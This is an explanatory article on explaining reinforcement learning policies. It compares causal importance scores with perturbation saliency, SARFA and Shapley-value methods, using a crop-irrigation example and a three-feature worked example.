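# Causal and associational explanations of reinforcement learning policies: how much each state and time step matters to an action

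## Asking why a policy chose an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment to collect as much reward as possible over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state of the environment. The policy is often a neural network, and an engineer cannot tell from its weights why it gave one action and not another. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to find the reason. Its methods commonly score each part of the state by how much it mattered to the action, and a few also score earlier states and actions. Different methods can give different scores even for a very simple policy, often because their designers mean different things by "mattered".

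### A policy that waters a crop

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy irrigation problem that shows the parts at work. The state on each day has three features: humidity, crop weight and solar radiation. The action is the amount of water, and the aim is a large harvest. Two equations drive the field:

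humidity = 0.3 × previous humidity + 0.7 × rainfall

growth = 0.07 × (1 − (0.4 × humidity + 0.6 × irrigation − radiation²)²) + 0.03 × noise

The simulation draws rainfall, radiation and noise at random between 0 and 1. Growth peaks when the inner bracket is zero, so the ideal amount of water is (radiation² − 0.4 × humidity) / 0.6. The policy multiplies this ideal by a factor that depends on the crop:

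irrigation = (radiation² − 0.4 × humidity) / 0.6 × (1.6 × crop weight + 0.2)

The factor equals 1 at a crop weight of 0.5, so lighter crops get too little water and heavier ones too much. On a day with humidity 0.12, crop weight 0.44 and radiation 0.70, the policy gives 0.67, but the ideal is 0.74. The policy is a fixed formula rather than a neural network, so anyone can check an explanation of it against the formula.

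A trajectory records the state, action, reward and next state at each step of a run. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of future rewards if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. The discount factor γ shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. In the farmer's field, the Q-value of giving 0.67 today is the expected discounted sum of rewards from watering that much today and following the policy on every later day.

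### What the answer looks like

To explain why a policy chose an action in a given state, Wang and colleagues use an importance vector, which holds one number for each state feature. In their example, the vector [0.8, 0.1, 0.1] for humidity, crop weight and radiation would mean that humidity accounts for most of today's decision. They extend this idea to earlier time steps and call it temporal importance. Each earlier action gets a number for its effect on today's action, and each earlier state gets its own vector, which shows, for example, how much yesterday's humidity mattered to today's watering.

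The answer is local, meaning that it explains one action on one day rather than the whole policy. The policy need not be good, since one can also ask why a bad rule overwatered. Wang and colleagues take as given the policy, its Q-values, a set of recorded trajectories and a causal diagram. They calculate a feature's importance from how the action, or in a variant its Q-value, would have changed had that feature been different.

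"Had a feature been different" is imprecise because it doesn't specify whether other features would change too. For example, a model of the crop field is needed to determine whether higher humidity would also have made the crop heavier, and whether the explanation should allow for that change.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The usual tool is a structural causal model (SCM). *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines an SCM as a set of observed variables, a set of unobserved variables (the noise terms), a function for each observed variable that computes it from its direct causes and some of the unobserved variables, and a probability distribution over the unobserved variables. In the irrigation example, the noise in crop growth stands for whatever the equations leave out, such as temperature or carbon dioxide in the air.

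A causal graph shows the same model as dots and arrows, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Rainfall points to humidity, and humidity, crop weight and radiation all point to irrigation. Wang and colleagues call the layout of the graph, without the equations, its skeleton. The policy is one of the equations, so the action has causes in the model. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning models don't specify how the action is chosen, while an SCM includes the mechanism that sets it, such as the manager's restocking rule in their inventory example.

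The graph for the field also has an arrow from humidity to crop weight. This is an intra-state relation, a causal link between two features of the same day's state, and much of the later argument depends on such links. The published example doesn't specify which day's irrigation the growth equation uses. The ideal amount of water given above is correct only if growth depends on the same day's water. But Wang and colleagues also trace a path from today's humidity through today's crop weight to today's irrigation, which forms a cycle unless today's crop weight depends on earlier irrigation instead. The figures in the next paragraphs use the same day's water.

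An SCM supports three kinds of question, which Bareinboim and colleagues label seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing means reading the records. On days when the policy gave 0.2 water to a crop of weight 0.44, growth averages about 0.085, almost the maximum. This is because the policy gives such a crop so little water only when the weather means it needs little.

Doing means setting a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it. If the farmer fixes irrigation at 0.2 regardless of the weather, written do(irrigation = 0.2), average growth drops to about 0.078.

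Imagining means asking a counterfactual about one particular case. Suppose the crop grew by 0.090 on the day the policy gave 0.67. If the policy had given 0.2 that day, the crop would have grown by about 0.083.

Without noise, the growth equation gives 0.070 for that day, so the noise must have contributed 0.020, a little more than its average of 0.015. To compute the counterfactual, one keeps that 0.020, replaces the actual irrigation with 0.2, and recalculates growth. An intervention would instead average over all the noise that might have occurred. Wang and colleagues use counterfactuals for a single decision because they want the effect in this state, with this noise.

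The gap between seeing and doing is small in the field, but it can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments, where age runs from 0 to 1 and physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 or over and treatment 1 to everyone else. Treatment 0 is better because it cures any patient younger than 0.4, while treatment 1 cures only those younger than 0.4 − Δ, for some positive Δ below 0.4. If Δ = 0.2 and ages are spread evenly, giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients, and giving everyone treatment 1 would cure only 20%. But in the clinic's records, nobody recovers under treatment 0, which only the oldest patients receive, and 25% recover under treatment 1, so anyone who relied on the observed rates would pick the worse treatment.

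### Three things to explain

The question "Why did the policy water 0.67?" can mean at least three things, and the right score for a feature depends on which one the asker has in mind.

The question may be only about how the policy's output depends on its inputs, ignoring how the field behaves. Raising humidity from 0.12 to 0.22 in the policy's formula, while keeping crop weight and radiation fixed, lowers the output from 0.67 to 0.61. Finding this requires only the ability to run the policy on altered inputs, not any knowledge of farming. Rainfall gets a score of zero because it isn't an input to the policy.

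The question may be about the policy together with its environment, in which case rainfall matters. An extra 0.14 of rain raises humidity by about 0.1, which cuts the watering by about 0.06, even before counting any change in the crop. Humidity may also affect the action through crop weight. Calculating either effect requires a causal model of the field, and the score is only as good as that model.

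The question may instead be about the reward, and explaining the reward can be very different from explaining the action. The policy uses crop weight, so an accurate explanation of the 0.67 has to include it. But the ideal amount of water does not depend on crop weight, and the policy loses growth by taking it into account. Explaining what made the harvest good or bad therefore requires a different measurement. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) presents a method that adds small shifts to a policy's actions, lets the states respond, and tracks the effects on the total reward of the episode. The method then produces a simpler causal model of which aspects of the states and actions most affected performance.

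The word "importance" can refer to measurements of different objects, so a paper's importance scores may not describe the policy. One study in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, then scores each feature by the average size of the derivative of the next state with respect to that feature. In CartPole, a simulation in which a cart must keep a pole upright, the pole's angle has the highest score, 1.00, and the study counts this as a success because it agrees with physics. But the policy does not appear in the derivative, so a policy that ignored the pole's angle would get the same score in the same states. The score measures how much the angle matters to the motion of the cart and pole, which is a fact about the environment alone.

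Much of the later disagreement comes from confusing questions about the policy in its field with questions about the function. A method that gives rainfall no importance is wrong about the policy in its field but correct about the function.

### Where the causal measure came from

The causal importance vector comes from Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, and the Georgia Institute of Technology, who saw two faults in the methods of the time. First, most were "associational", the group's term for scores computed without a causal model of the state features. Wang and colleagues argued that such scores measure the correlation between a feature and an action, and can mislead because a correlated feature need not be the cause. Second, existing scores related an action only to the state at the same step, so they missed the contributions of earlier states and actions. In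 *Causal explanation for reinforcement learning*, the version that *Applied Intelligence* put online in June 2023, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) moved this second point into the abstract, where they wrote that interaction over time makes a policy harder to explain than an ordinary classifier. The group also argued that people prefer causal explanations, but ran no test with people.

Wang and colleagues criticize earlier methods for relying on correlation, but one method they cite blurs a patch of a game screen and measures how the policy's output changes. This is an experiment on the policy's input and does not use correlations in recorded data. A stronger version of their criticism, also in the introduction, is that older scores measure only a feature's direct effect on the action, with the other inputs held fixed, while the causal score measures its total effect, including its effect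 through other features.

Two earlier groups used causal models or counterfactuals to explain reinforcement learning. Madumal and colleagues (2020) used a causal model to trace an action forward to its purpose. For the irrigation policy, Wang and colleagues say, this would give an explanation such as "the agent waters now to increase crop weight, and with it the final yield". It would not measure how much humidity or radiation mattered to the action. Olson and colleagues (2021) generated altered states, close to the real one, in which the agent would have acted differently. Wang and colleagues object that this method ignores the causal links between features, so an altered state may be one that could not occur, and that it does not account for the effect of earlier steps.

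Explainable reinforcement learning has no agreed taxonomy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, selected up to 2024, and sorts them by what they explain. It counts 176 for the policy as a whole, 90 for a single action and 13 for a sequence of steps. Within the single-action group, it classes 54 papers as feature importance and 31 as expected outcomes, which justify an action by what it is likely to lead to. It places the work of Madumal and colleagues under expected outcomes, in a group of five papers headed "causal lens", and that of Olson and colleagues under feature importance.

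Saulières's survey does not list the paper by Wang and colleagues, but the paper belongs with feature importance because it explains single actions by scoring features. Its method resembles that of the "causal lens" papers, except that they use the causal model to trace an action's results, while Wang and colleagues use it to trace how features affect the action. Temporal importance fits the survey's scheme less well. Like few other methods, it looks back over a sequence, but it still explains one action. The survey's methods for finding the important elements of a sequence instead identify which steps, states or actions mattered for reaching an objective.

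## Scoring state features by gradients, perturbations and Shapley values

Wang and colleagues compare their causal score with methods that each take a trained policy (or its Q-values) and one state, alter or hide part of the state, and measure how the output changes. These methods differ in how they alter the state, which output they measure and how they turn the change into a score.

### Changing one number in the state

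Some policies receive a short list of numbers rather than a picture. For these, Wang and colleagues give a saliency formula, written here for a policy π and a state s with n features:

saliency of feature i = |π(s₁, …, sᵢ + δ, …, sₙ) − π(s₁, …, sₙ)| / δ

A perturbation method raises feature i by a small amount δ, leaves the other features unchanged, runs the policy again, and divides the size of the change in the action by δ. Repeating this for each feature gives one score per feature.

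The rule for the ideal amount of water in the irrigation problem makes a convenient two-feature policy:

irrigation = (radiation² − 0.4 × humidity) / 0.6

At humidity 0.12 and radiation 0.70, the rule sets the water to 0.737. With δ = 0.1, raising humidity to 0.22 lowers the water to 0.670, a change of 0.067, so humidity scores 0.67. Raising radiation to 0.80 instead gives 0.987, a change of 0.25, so radiation scores 2.5. Lowering radiation by 0.1 gives it a score of 2.17, which differs because the rule squares radiation. Wang and colleagues average the two directions when they compute their own causal score, and doing the same here gives radiation a score of 2.33.

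These scores are per unit of the feature. If the farmer recorded humidity in percent rather than as a fraction, the humidity score would fall by a factor of 100 even though the policy hadn't changed, so comparing features in different units requires care.

As δ shrinks, the score approaches the size of the derivative of the action with respect to the feature. Gradient saliency, also called Jacobian saliency, uses this derivative directly. For a policy that picks from a list of actions, the derivative of the action itself is useless, since a tiny change in the state almost never flips the choice. Researchers therefore differentiate a number behind the choice, such as the Q-value. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, describe the version for game screens:

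w = ∂Q(s, a) / ∂s, evaluated at the current screen

The gradient method takes a screen and an action and returns one derivative for each pixel, which we can draw as a heat map over the screen. It takes little compute but requires access to the network's internals.

### Blurring and masking the screen

Gradient maps of game screens tend to be hard to read. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) attribute this to the fact that moving every pixel a little in the direction of the gradient usually produces a picture that no game would show. They instead blurred one small patch of the screen, a change that has a visual meaning.

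Let I be the current frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is close to 1 at the pixel (i, j) and fades to 0 around it. The altered frame is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Near (i, j) the frame is blurred, and elsewhere it is unchanged. If the ball in Pong lies under the patch, the network can no longer tell exactly where the ball is. The saliency of the location at time t is

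S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖πᵤ(I₁:ₜ) − πᵤ(I′₁:ₜ)‖²

Here I₁:ₜ is the sequence of frames up to now, and I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with only the current frame blurred. πᵤ gives the logits, the raw numbers that the network's last step converts into action probabilities. A second map uses ½ |V(I₁:ₜ) − V(I′₁:ₜ)|², where V is the agent's estimate of the value of the current situation. Greydanus and colleagues blurred around every fifth pixel in each direction, which required 256 altered frames per map for their 80 × 80 frames.

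The best check in the paper trained some agents to predict an expert agent's moves while "hint pixels" at the top of the frame encoded those moves. Control agents got random hint pixels. The two groups looked the same in play, but the first group's saliency maps highlighted the hints. The agents are now dated, since they were small networks playing six Atari games. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) later argued that such maps are better for exploring a policy than for explaining it. The blur score is still a standard baseline, and it is the one Wang and colleagues name when they describe associational saliency.

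Squaring the difference has a cost. The score shows that a patch affected the policy but not whether it made the chosen action more or less likely. The object score that Iyer and colleagues propose keeps the sign. Their program finds the objects on the screen by matching them against stored images, paints over one object with the background colour, and computes

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

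An object is "good" if w is positive, meaning that removing it lowers the expected reward, and "bad" if w is negative. Scoring objects rather than pixels makes the output much easier to read in a game like Ms. Pac-Man.

The Q-value of an action includes everything good or bad about the situation. An object that raises or lowers the Q-values of all actions by the same amount can therefore get a large score, even though it has no effect on the choice between them.

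### Counting only what is specific to the action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this problem with a chess position in which White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but both earlier kinds of score highlight it because losing it would badly hurt White whatever move White plays. The map based on changes in the policy also highlights a black pawn on c6, because removing that pawn improves a different bishop move, even though it doesn't change the value of the move to b6.

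Their score, SARFA, has two parts. The first is specificity. It converts the Q-values into shares that sum to 1, and measures how much the share of the chosen action â drops when the state s becomes the altered state s′:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

The second is relevance. It computes the same kind of shares among the other actions only, and compares them before and after the change. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they diverge:

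K = 1 / (1 + D)

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

To illustrate the score, suppose the agent has three legal moves with Q-values 2, 1 and 0, and plays the first.

| Piece removed | New Q-values | Drop in Q-value of the chosen move | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
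| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The score excludes the queen, as intended, and ranks the knight first. Removing the pawn doesn't change the chosen move's Q-value, so the simple drop in Q-value gives the pawn zero. Specificity still gives the pawn some weight, because removing it reduces the chosen move's share of the total, and relevance only partly offsets this. The relevance penalty can be larger when there are dozens of legal moves.

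Whether the pawn should score low depends on the question. SARFA is meant to score how much a feature matters to why the chosen move is good, and the pawn has nothing to do with that. But the agent in the example would have played the third move without the pawn, so an explanation of what made the difference to its choice should include the pawn.

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 100 chess puzzles in which three strong players had marked the important pieces. It separated marked from unmarked pieces with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and did better than the two earlier methods. This is good evidence that SARFA's maps match how experts understand a position, but weaker evidence about how Stockfish, the chess engine being explained, chooses its moves, because it may do so in a way no human would.

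The paper also lists three limits. The method removes pieces, so it can't score an empty square, which is often important in chess. Removing pieces can create states that are impossible in the game, so the team had to forbid removing kings. The method scores every feature separately, ignoring any dependence between features.

The last limit can be serious even without a causal link between the features. If two knights both guard the bishop, removing either one changes nothing, since the other still guards it. Both knights therefore score zero, although the move depends on having at least one of them.

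### Sharing out the credit

Shapley values deal with such cases by removing features in every possible combination. They come from cooperative game theory, where a set of players F produces some outcome together and one wants to divide the credit. Let v(C) be the outcome that a group C achieves on its own. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ over groups C without i of [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

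The first bracket is the proportion of all the orders in which the players could join where exactly the members of the group C come before i. The second is the amount i adds by joining C. So φᵢ is the average amount i adds over all joining orders.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate Shapley values with a parliament whose three parties have 49, 49 and 2 members. Any two parties form a majority, so the party that joins second always completes it. Each party comes second in a third of the possible orders, so all three have a value of 1/3 despite their different sizes. Shapley proved that averaging each player's contribution over all orders is the only way to divide the credit that meets four conditions, including that the values add up to the whole outcome and that a player who never adds anything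 gets nothing.

When Shapley values are used to explain a policy, the features of the state are the players and the policy's output is the outcome. The network needs a complete state as input, so hidden features have to be filled in, usually by averaging the output over values they might take. The widely used software package SHAP draws those values as if the features were independent. Another option is to draw them from states consistent with the known features. When features are correlated, the two methods can give the same feature quite different credit.

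In the two-feature watering rule, humidity and radiation are independent, so the choice doesn't matter. The long-run averages of humidity and radiation² are 0.5 and 1/3, which makes the average irrigation 0.222. On the day in question the rule gives 0.737. The Shapley values are 0.261 for radiation and 0.253 for humidity, which sum to the difference of 0.514.

The saliency formula gave radiation more than three times the importance of humidity for the same rule on the same day. The saliency and Shapley results are both correct. Saliency measures how strongly a small change in a feature would affect the output, and the rule is very sensitive to radiation. Shapley values measure how much each feature's actual value moved the output from its average, and humidity was unusually low that day.

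Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, found that earlier researchers had often run SHAP on a policy or a value function without working out what the numbers meant. For a policy that gives action probabilities, they define the outcome for a group of known features C as

π_C(a | s) = Σ over states s′ of p(s′ | s_C) × π(a | s′)

where p(s′ | s_C) is how often the agent is in state s′, among the states it visits that share the known features. The resulting values show how much each feature contributed to the probability of the action.

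Shapley values for the value function are easier to misread. In one of their gridworlds, the best move is north in all four non-final squares, and the return is 8 from the lower two and 9 from the upper two. If both coordinates are hidden, the average predicted return is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces it to 8, whether or not the other coordinate is known, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But an agent that always goes north would do equally well without knowing its row, so the −0.5 explains only the prediction, not the agent's actions or performance.

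Beechey and colleagues therefore built a third score, SVERL-P, to explain performance. They hide features from the agent in one state, where it acts according to π_C, let it follow its normal policy everywhere else, and use the expected return as the outcome. In the gridworld, SVERL-P gives both coordinates zero. They also show how this differs from explaining the policy with the example of a driver at a junction where left and right are equally short. If the driver turns left on seeing a road sign and right otherwise, the sign contributes a lot to the action but nothing to performance.

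In the Taxi game, where the agent must collect a passenger and then drive to a destination, SVERL-P surprisingly gives a negative value to knowing the destination before the pick-up. This is because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location becomes more likely to drive to the destination too early. The trained agent always sees both, so the negative value depends on how one assumes an agent would behave with part of its view missing.

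The 2025 paper by the same three researchers extends this into a framework with separate scores for behaviour, outcomes and predictions. The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation, since n features have 2ⁿ combinations. The small Minesweeper board in the 2023 paper has 16 squares, which gives 65,536 combinations. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduced FastSVERL, which approximates the Shapley values and can work with data from other policies and with an agent that is still learning.

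### Following a policy through training

Most early work drew saliency maps for a few frames of a trained agent. Recent work also uses saliency to study how a policy develops during training. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and call an object's share the agent's "attention" to it. Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons so that the total stays the same. They measure attention on the same inputs throughout training, so any change in the shares must come from the network.

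In the Atari game Breakout, early in training and before the agents' scores had improved much, saliency moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle under all four learning algorithms compared. Later, the share of saliency on the bricks returned to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values or similar estimates from stored experience, but stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO. When the bricks were recoloured, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents were hardly affected. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the wall or the score display harmed none of the agents. The saliency shares had indicated a weakness that the ordinary scores didn't show.

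A second result is less convincing because it compares a competent policy with a poor one. Simulated arms had to press the correct one of four buttons. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied heavily on joint and muscle signals, while agents trained with buttons that moved around showed more saliency on the buttons. Beylier and colleagues take this as a sign that the first group had overfitted to fixed positions. But the agents with moving buttons had barely learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average against 76.4 for the others.

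*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) replaces scores with the connected region of states around a given state in which the policy keeps the same action, and the smallest changes that alter that action. It finds both by searching outwards from the state, one unit of change at a time. This suits discrete actions, because a small δ usually leaves the action unchanged and the saliency formula then returns zero for every feature. In one Taxi state, the trained agent picked up the passenger, and the region contained only 3 states, which differed only in the destination. In another, it drove south, and the region contained 125 states. Halfway through training, the agent had driven north in that second state, away from the passenger, and any single change to the state altered its action. The search is exact and only requires querying the policy, but it is slow when the region is large, and the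 explanations are hard to interpret when the features are raw pixels. Like the scoring methods, it changes features without checking whether the environment could produce the resulting state.

### Why an earlier state gets no score

As their designers used them, none of these methods measures how an earlier state of the environment led to the current action. The saliency formula doesn't because yesterday's humidity, like rainfall, isn't an input to the watering rule, so changing it while today's features stay fixed doesn't change the action.

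Yesterday's humidity affected today's watering, because 30% of it carries over to today. An extra 0.1 yesterday would have made today's humidity 0.03 higher and today's watering 0.02 lower. This effect passes entirely through today's humidity, which the formula holds fixed, so the formula leaves it out.

Wang and colleagues' criticism that such scores miss earlier steps is true of their saliency formula, but it needs qualifying for networks that have a memory or receive several frames. The network that Greydanus and colleagues studied has a memory, so its output depends on all the frames so far, but they chose to blur only the latest one. Blurring an earlier frame instead could also give a score above zero. Because the later frames would stay as recorded, that score would measure what the network had retained from the earlier frame, but would miss any effect of the earlier situation on how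 the game went afterwards.

Greydanus and colleagues roughly tested the role of memory by shrinking the network's memory signal by 1% and measuring the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They warned that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The test also can't show which earlier frame the memory came from.

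## Correlation, direct effect and total effect

Yesterday's humidity influences today's watering through today's humidity. A feature can also influence the action through another feature of the same state. Perturbation saliency leaves out both routes. Wang and colleagues call such scores associational, but a score that leaves out a causal route is different from a correlation, and a small example from their paper shows how much the two can differ.

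### One step and three features

The example has a single time step. The policy receives three features, S1, S2 and S3, and returns a number, the action A. A further variable, Vp, affects S3 but is not an input to the policy. The constants and scores in the paper correspond to these equations:

S1 = U1

S2 = 2 × S1 + U2

S3 = −Vp + U3

A = S1 − 2 × S2² + 3 × S3 + Ua

The U terms are noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. S1 affects the action directly, because the policy uses it, and indirectly, because it changes S2.

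In Wang and colleagues' worked example, S1 is 0.50 and U2 is −0.14, so S2 is 2 × 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.86. S3 is −0.88 and Ua is −0.23, which makes the action about −3.8. The paper prints 3.83, which seems to be missing a minus sign. This doesn't affect the scores, which depend only on how much the action changes.

If S1 rises by δ = 0.1, to 0.60, while S2 stays at 0.86, only the first term of the policy changes, so the action rises by 0.1. Dividing this rise by δ gives a direct effect of +1, the same score the saliency formula gives.

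To find the total effect, let S2 respond. It becomes 2 × 0.60 − 0.14 = 1.06, and its square rises from 0.7396 to 1.1236:

change in A = 0.1 − 2 × (1.1236 − 0.7396) = −0.668

Dividing by δ gives −6.68. A higher S1 therefore raises the action slightly if S2 stays fixed, but lowers it a lot if S2 changes in response. Wang and colleagues' causal importance score takes absolute values, so it would be 6.68 and would not show the change of sign.

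The score of −6.68 is counterfactual because it keeps this case's noise. Averaging over U2 instead gives the effect of an intervention across all cases with S1 at 0.50. The average of S2² is then 4 × S1² + 1, so the average action changes by 0.1 − 2 × 4 × (0.36 − 0.25) = −0.78, and the score is −7.8. The two scores differ because the policy squares S2, so the effect of raising S2 depends on its starting value, which U2 had made a little lower than usual in this case.

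S2 doesn't affect any other feature, so its direct and total effects are the same. Raising S2 from 0.86 to 0.96 changes the action by −2 × (0.9216 − 0.7396) = −0.364, which gives a score of −3.64.

A score based on correlation would be different for S2. Across many recorded cases, S1 would on average be higher when S2 is 0.96 than when it is 0.86, because a high S2 is often the result of a high S1. With this noise, S1 is on average 0.4 times S2, so it is 0.04 higher in the first group, which adds 0.04 to the action. The observed difference in the action is therefore −0.364 + 0.04 = −0.324, or −3.24 per unit of S2. S1 is a confounder, a common cause of S2 and the action that distorts the observed relationship between them.

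| Variable | Correlation in the records | Direct effect | Total effect, averaged over noise | Total effect in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | −7.8 | 1 | −7.8 | −6.68 |
| S2 | −3.24 | −3.64 | −3.64 | −3.64 |
| S3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vp | −3 | not an input | −3 | −3 |

S1 is the least important of the three features by direct effect but the most important by total effect. Its correlation with the action equals its average total effect, because nothing else in the model causes both S1 and the action. The saliency score of +1 is far from that correlation.

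### Is saliency associational?

Wang and colleagues derive the saliency formula from their own by replacing intervention with conditioning, which means selecting the cases where a variable has a given value. Their saliency formula conditions on the whole state, with one feature altered and the others at their recorded values. In the example, it selects cases where S1 is 0.60, S2 is 0.86 and S3 is −0.88. Apart from these three inputs, the action depends only on Ua, which is unrelated to the state, so no confounder remains. Selecting those cases therefore gives the same average action as setting the three inputs by hand. This means that conditioning is not the real difference between the two formulas and does not make saliency a matter of correlation.

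The two scores for S1 therefore differ because one holds S2 fixed and the other lets it move. Both are causal effects.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, developed this position for prediction models in general. They treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, and distinguish each true feature of an object from the number the algorithm receives for that feature. The two are normally equal, but an intervention on the input changes the number without changing the object.

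In the irrigation problem, the true feature is the humidity of the field and the input is the reading that reaches the policy. If somebody tampered with the sensor so that it read 0.22 when the humidity was 0.12, the policy would give less water, but the crop wouldn't grow any differently before the policy acted. Saliency predicts what happens in this case. If somebody wet the field instead, the crop might change too, and the total effect predicts what happens then.

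Janzing and colleagues wanted to settle how Shapley values should fill in hidden features. Their simplest example is a function with two inputs that returns the first and ignores the second:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal in the data. Suppose both are 1. With both hidden, the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 of credit to divide between them.

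One option, the conditional Shapley value, is to fill in a hidden input from cases that match the known one. Learning that x₂ is 1 then implies that x₁ is 1, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. If x₁ is already known, learning x₂ does not change the expected output. Averaging over the two orders of learning the inputs gives x₂ a Shapley value of 0.25, although the function does not use x₂.

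The other option is to draw the hidden input from its overall distribution, whatever the known one is. Knowing x₂ then leaves the expected output at 0.5, so x₂ gets zero and x₁ gets the full 0.5. This is a marginal Shapley value, and Janzing and colleagues show that it corresponds to an intervention on the inputs:

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

Here Y is the output, X_T is the inputs that somebody sets, and X_rest is the other inputs, which keep their usual joint distribution. Calculating this uses only the causal knowledge that the inputs determine the output, so it doesn't require a causal graph of the outside world.

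Conditional Shapley values are associational because they can credit a feature merely for being correlated with one that the policy uses. The behaviour scores of Beechey and colleagues are conditional Shapley values, since they average over the states that share the known features. If a policy ignored one of two identical features, these scores would still give each feature half the credit, whereas a perturbation method would give the ignored feature zero.

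Atrey and colleagues also treat saliency as an intervention, but they are less satisfied with it. In their causal graph of a video game, the game state determines the pixels, and the network turns the pixels into action scores. A saliency method adds another cause of the pixels, such as a blur or a patch of background colour. This changes the pixels without changing the game state, so the game might never produce the altered image, and the network may never have learned a sensible response to it.

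Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change to a picture. Most saliency methods use distortions, which change the pixels but not the game state. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game state but keeps the concept under study, for example by reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry. A "fat-hand" intervention changes the game state in a way that also changes the concept, as moving the player can. For claims about what an agent has learned, they prefer to change the game state and have the game render the new picture. Their view is therefore closer to that of Wang and colleagues than their description of saliency suggests.

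Some researchers still defend the word "associational". Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, call the effect of changing one model input "inherently association". In their example, a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, but selling more ice cream doesn't cause more drownings.

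The model in this example predicts an outcome in the world, and its prediction can respond to an input that doesn't cause that outcome. A policy's output is the action itself, so when the policy gives less water in response to a higher humidity reading, the reading has caused the change in irrigation. The ice cream objection would apply to a Q-value, which predicts future reward, or to a second model trained to imitate the policy from its records.

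Cheng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, changing one feature has a non-zero average effect on the model's output if and only if that feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The features must include every relevant variable and nothing that the outcome causes. The model must match the probabilities in the data exactly, and the independences in the data must be the ones that the causal graph implies. The last condition fails when two features are copies of each other, as in the example from Janzing and colleagues, because no one can tell from the data alone which one matters. Anyone who can run the policy can find out by changing one copy at a time.

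### Impossible states and the source of a change

Wang and colleagues' objection that changing a single feature can produce an impossible state is a better argument than the label. In their example, a car drives along a road of fixed length, and its state includes the distance travelled and the distance left, which always add up to the road's length. A method that raises the distance travelled without changing the distance left runs the policy on a state where the two no longer add up to that length.

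Wang and colleagues concede that, in a Markov decision process, one feature of a state doesn't affect another at the same step. But they argue that when someone alters a feature by hand, the features that depend on it in the real world should change too. They also argue that the source of a change matters. The car's policy brakes when the distance left falls to a certain point, and the distance left falls because the car has travelled further. A saliency score assigns all the importance to the distance left and none to the distance travelled, which they regard as the underlying cause.

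The noise determines how serious the first objection is. In the one-step example, setting S1 to 0.60 while keeping S2 at 0.86 gives an unusual but possible state, since U2 could have been −0.34. The car has no such noise, so its altered state is impossible.

The causal method can also produce impossible states. To score the distance left, it sets that feature to a new value and cuts the link from its usual cause, the distance travelled, which stays the same. The policy then receives two distances that don't add up to the total, as it does under saliency. A causal model keeps the state consistent only when the altered feature is the cause, because its effects then change too.

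The reply also has different force for the three things one might want to explain.

If the question is about the policy as a function, the reply mostly fails. The policy's output for a state with inconsistent distances is a fact about the policy, and an engineer who worries about a faulty odometer needs to know it. The source of a change is irrelevant because the policy receives only the numbers. If the policy ignores the distance travelled, the correct score for that feature is zero.

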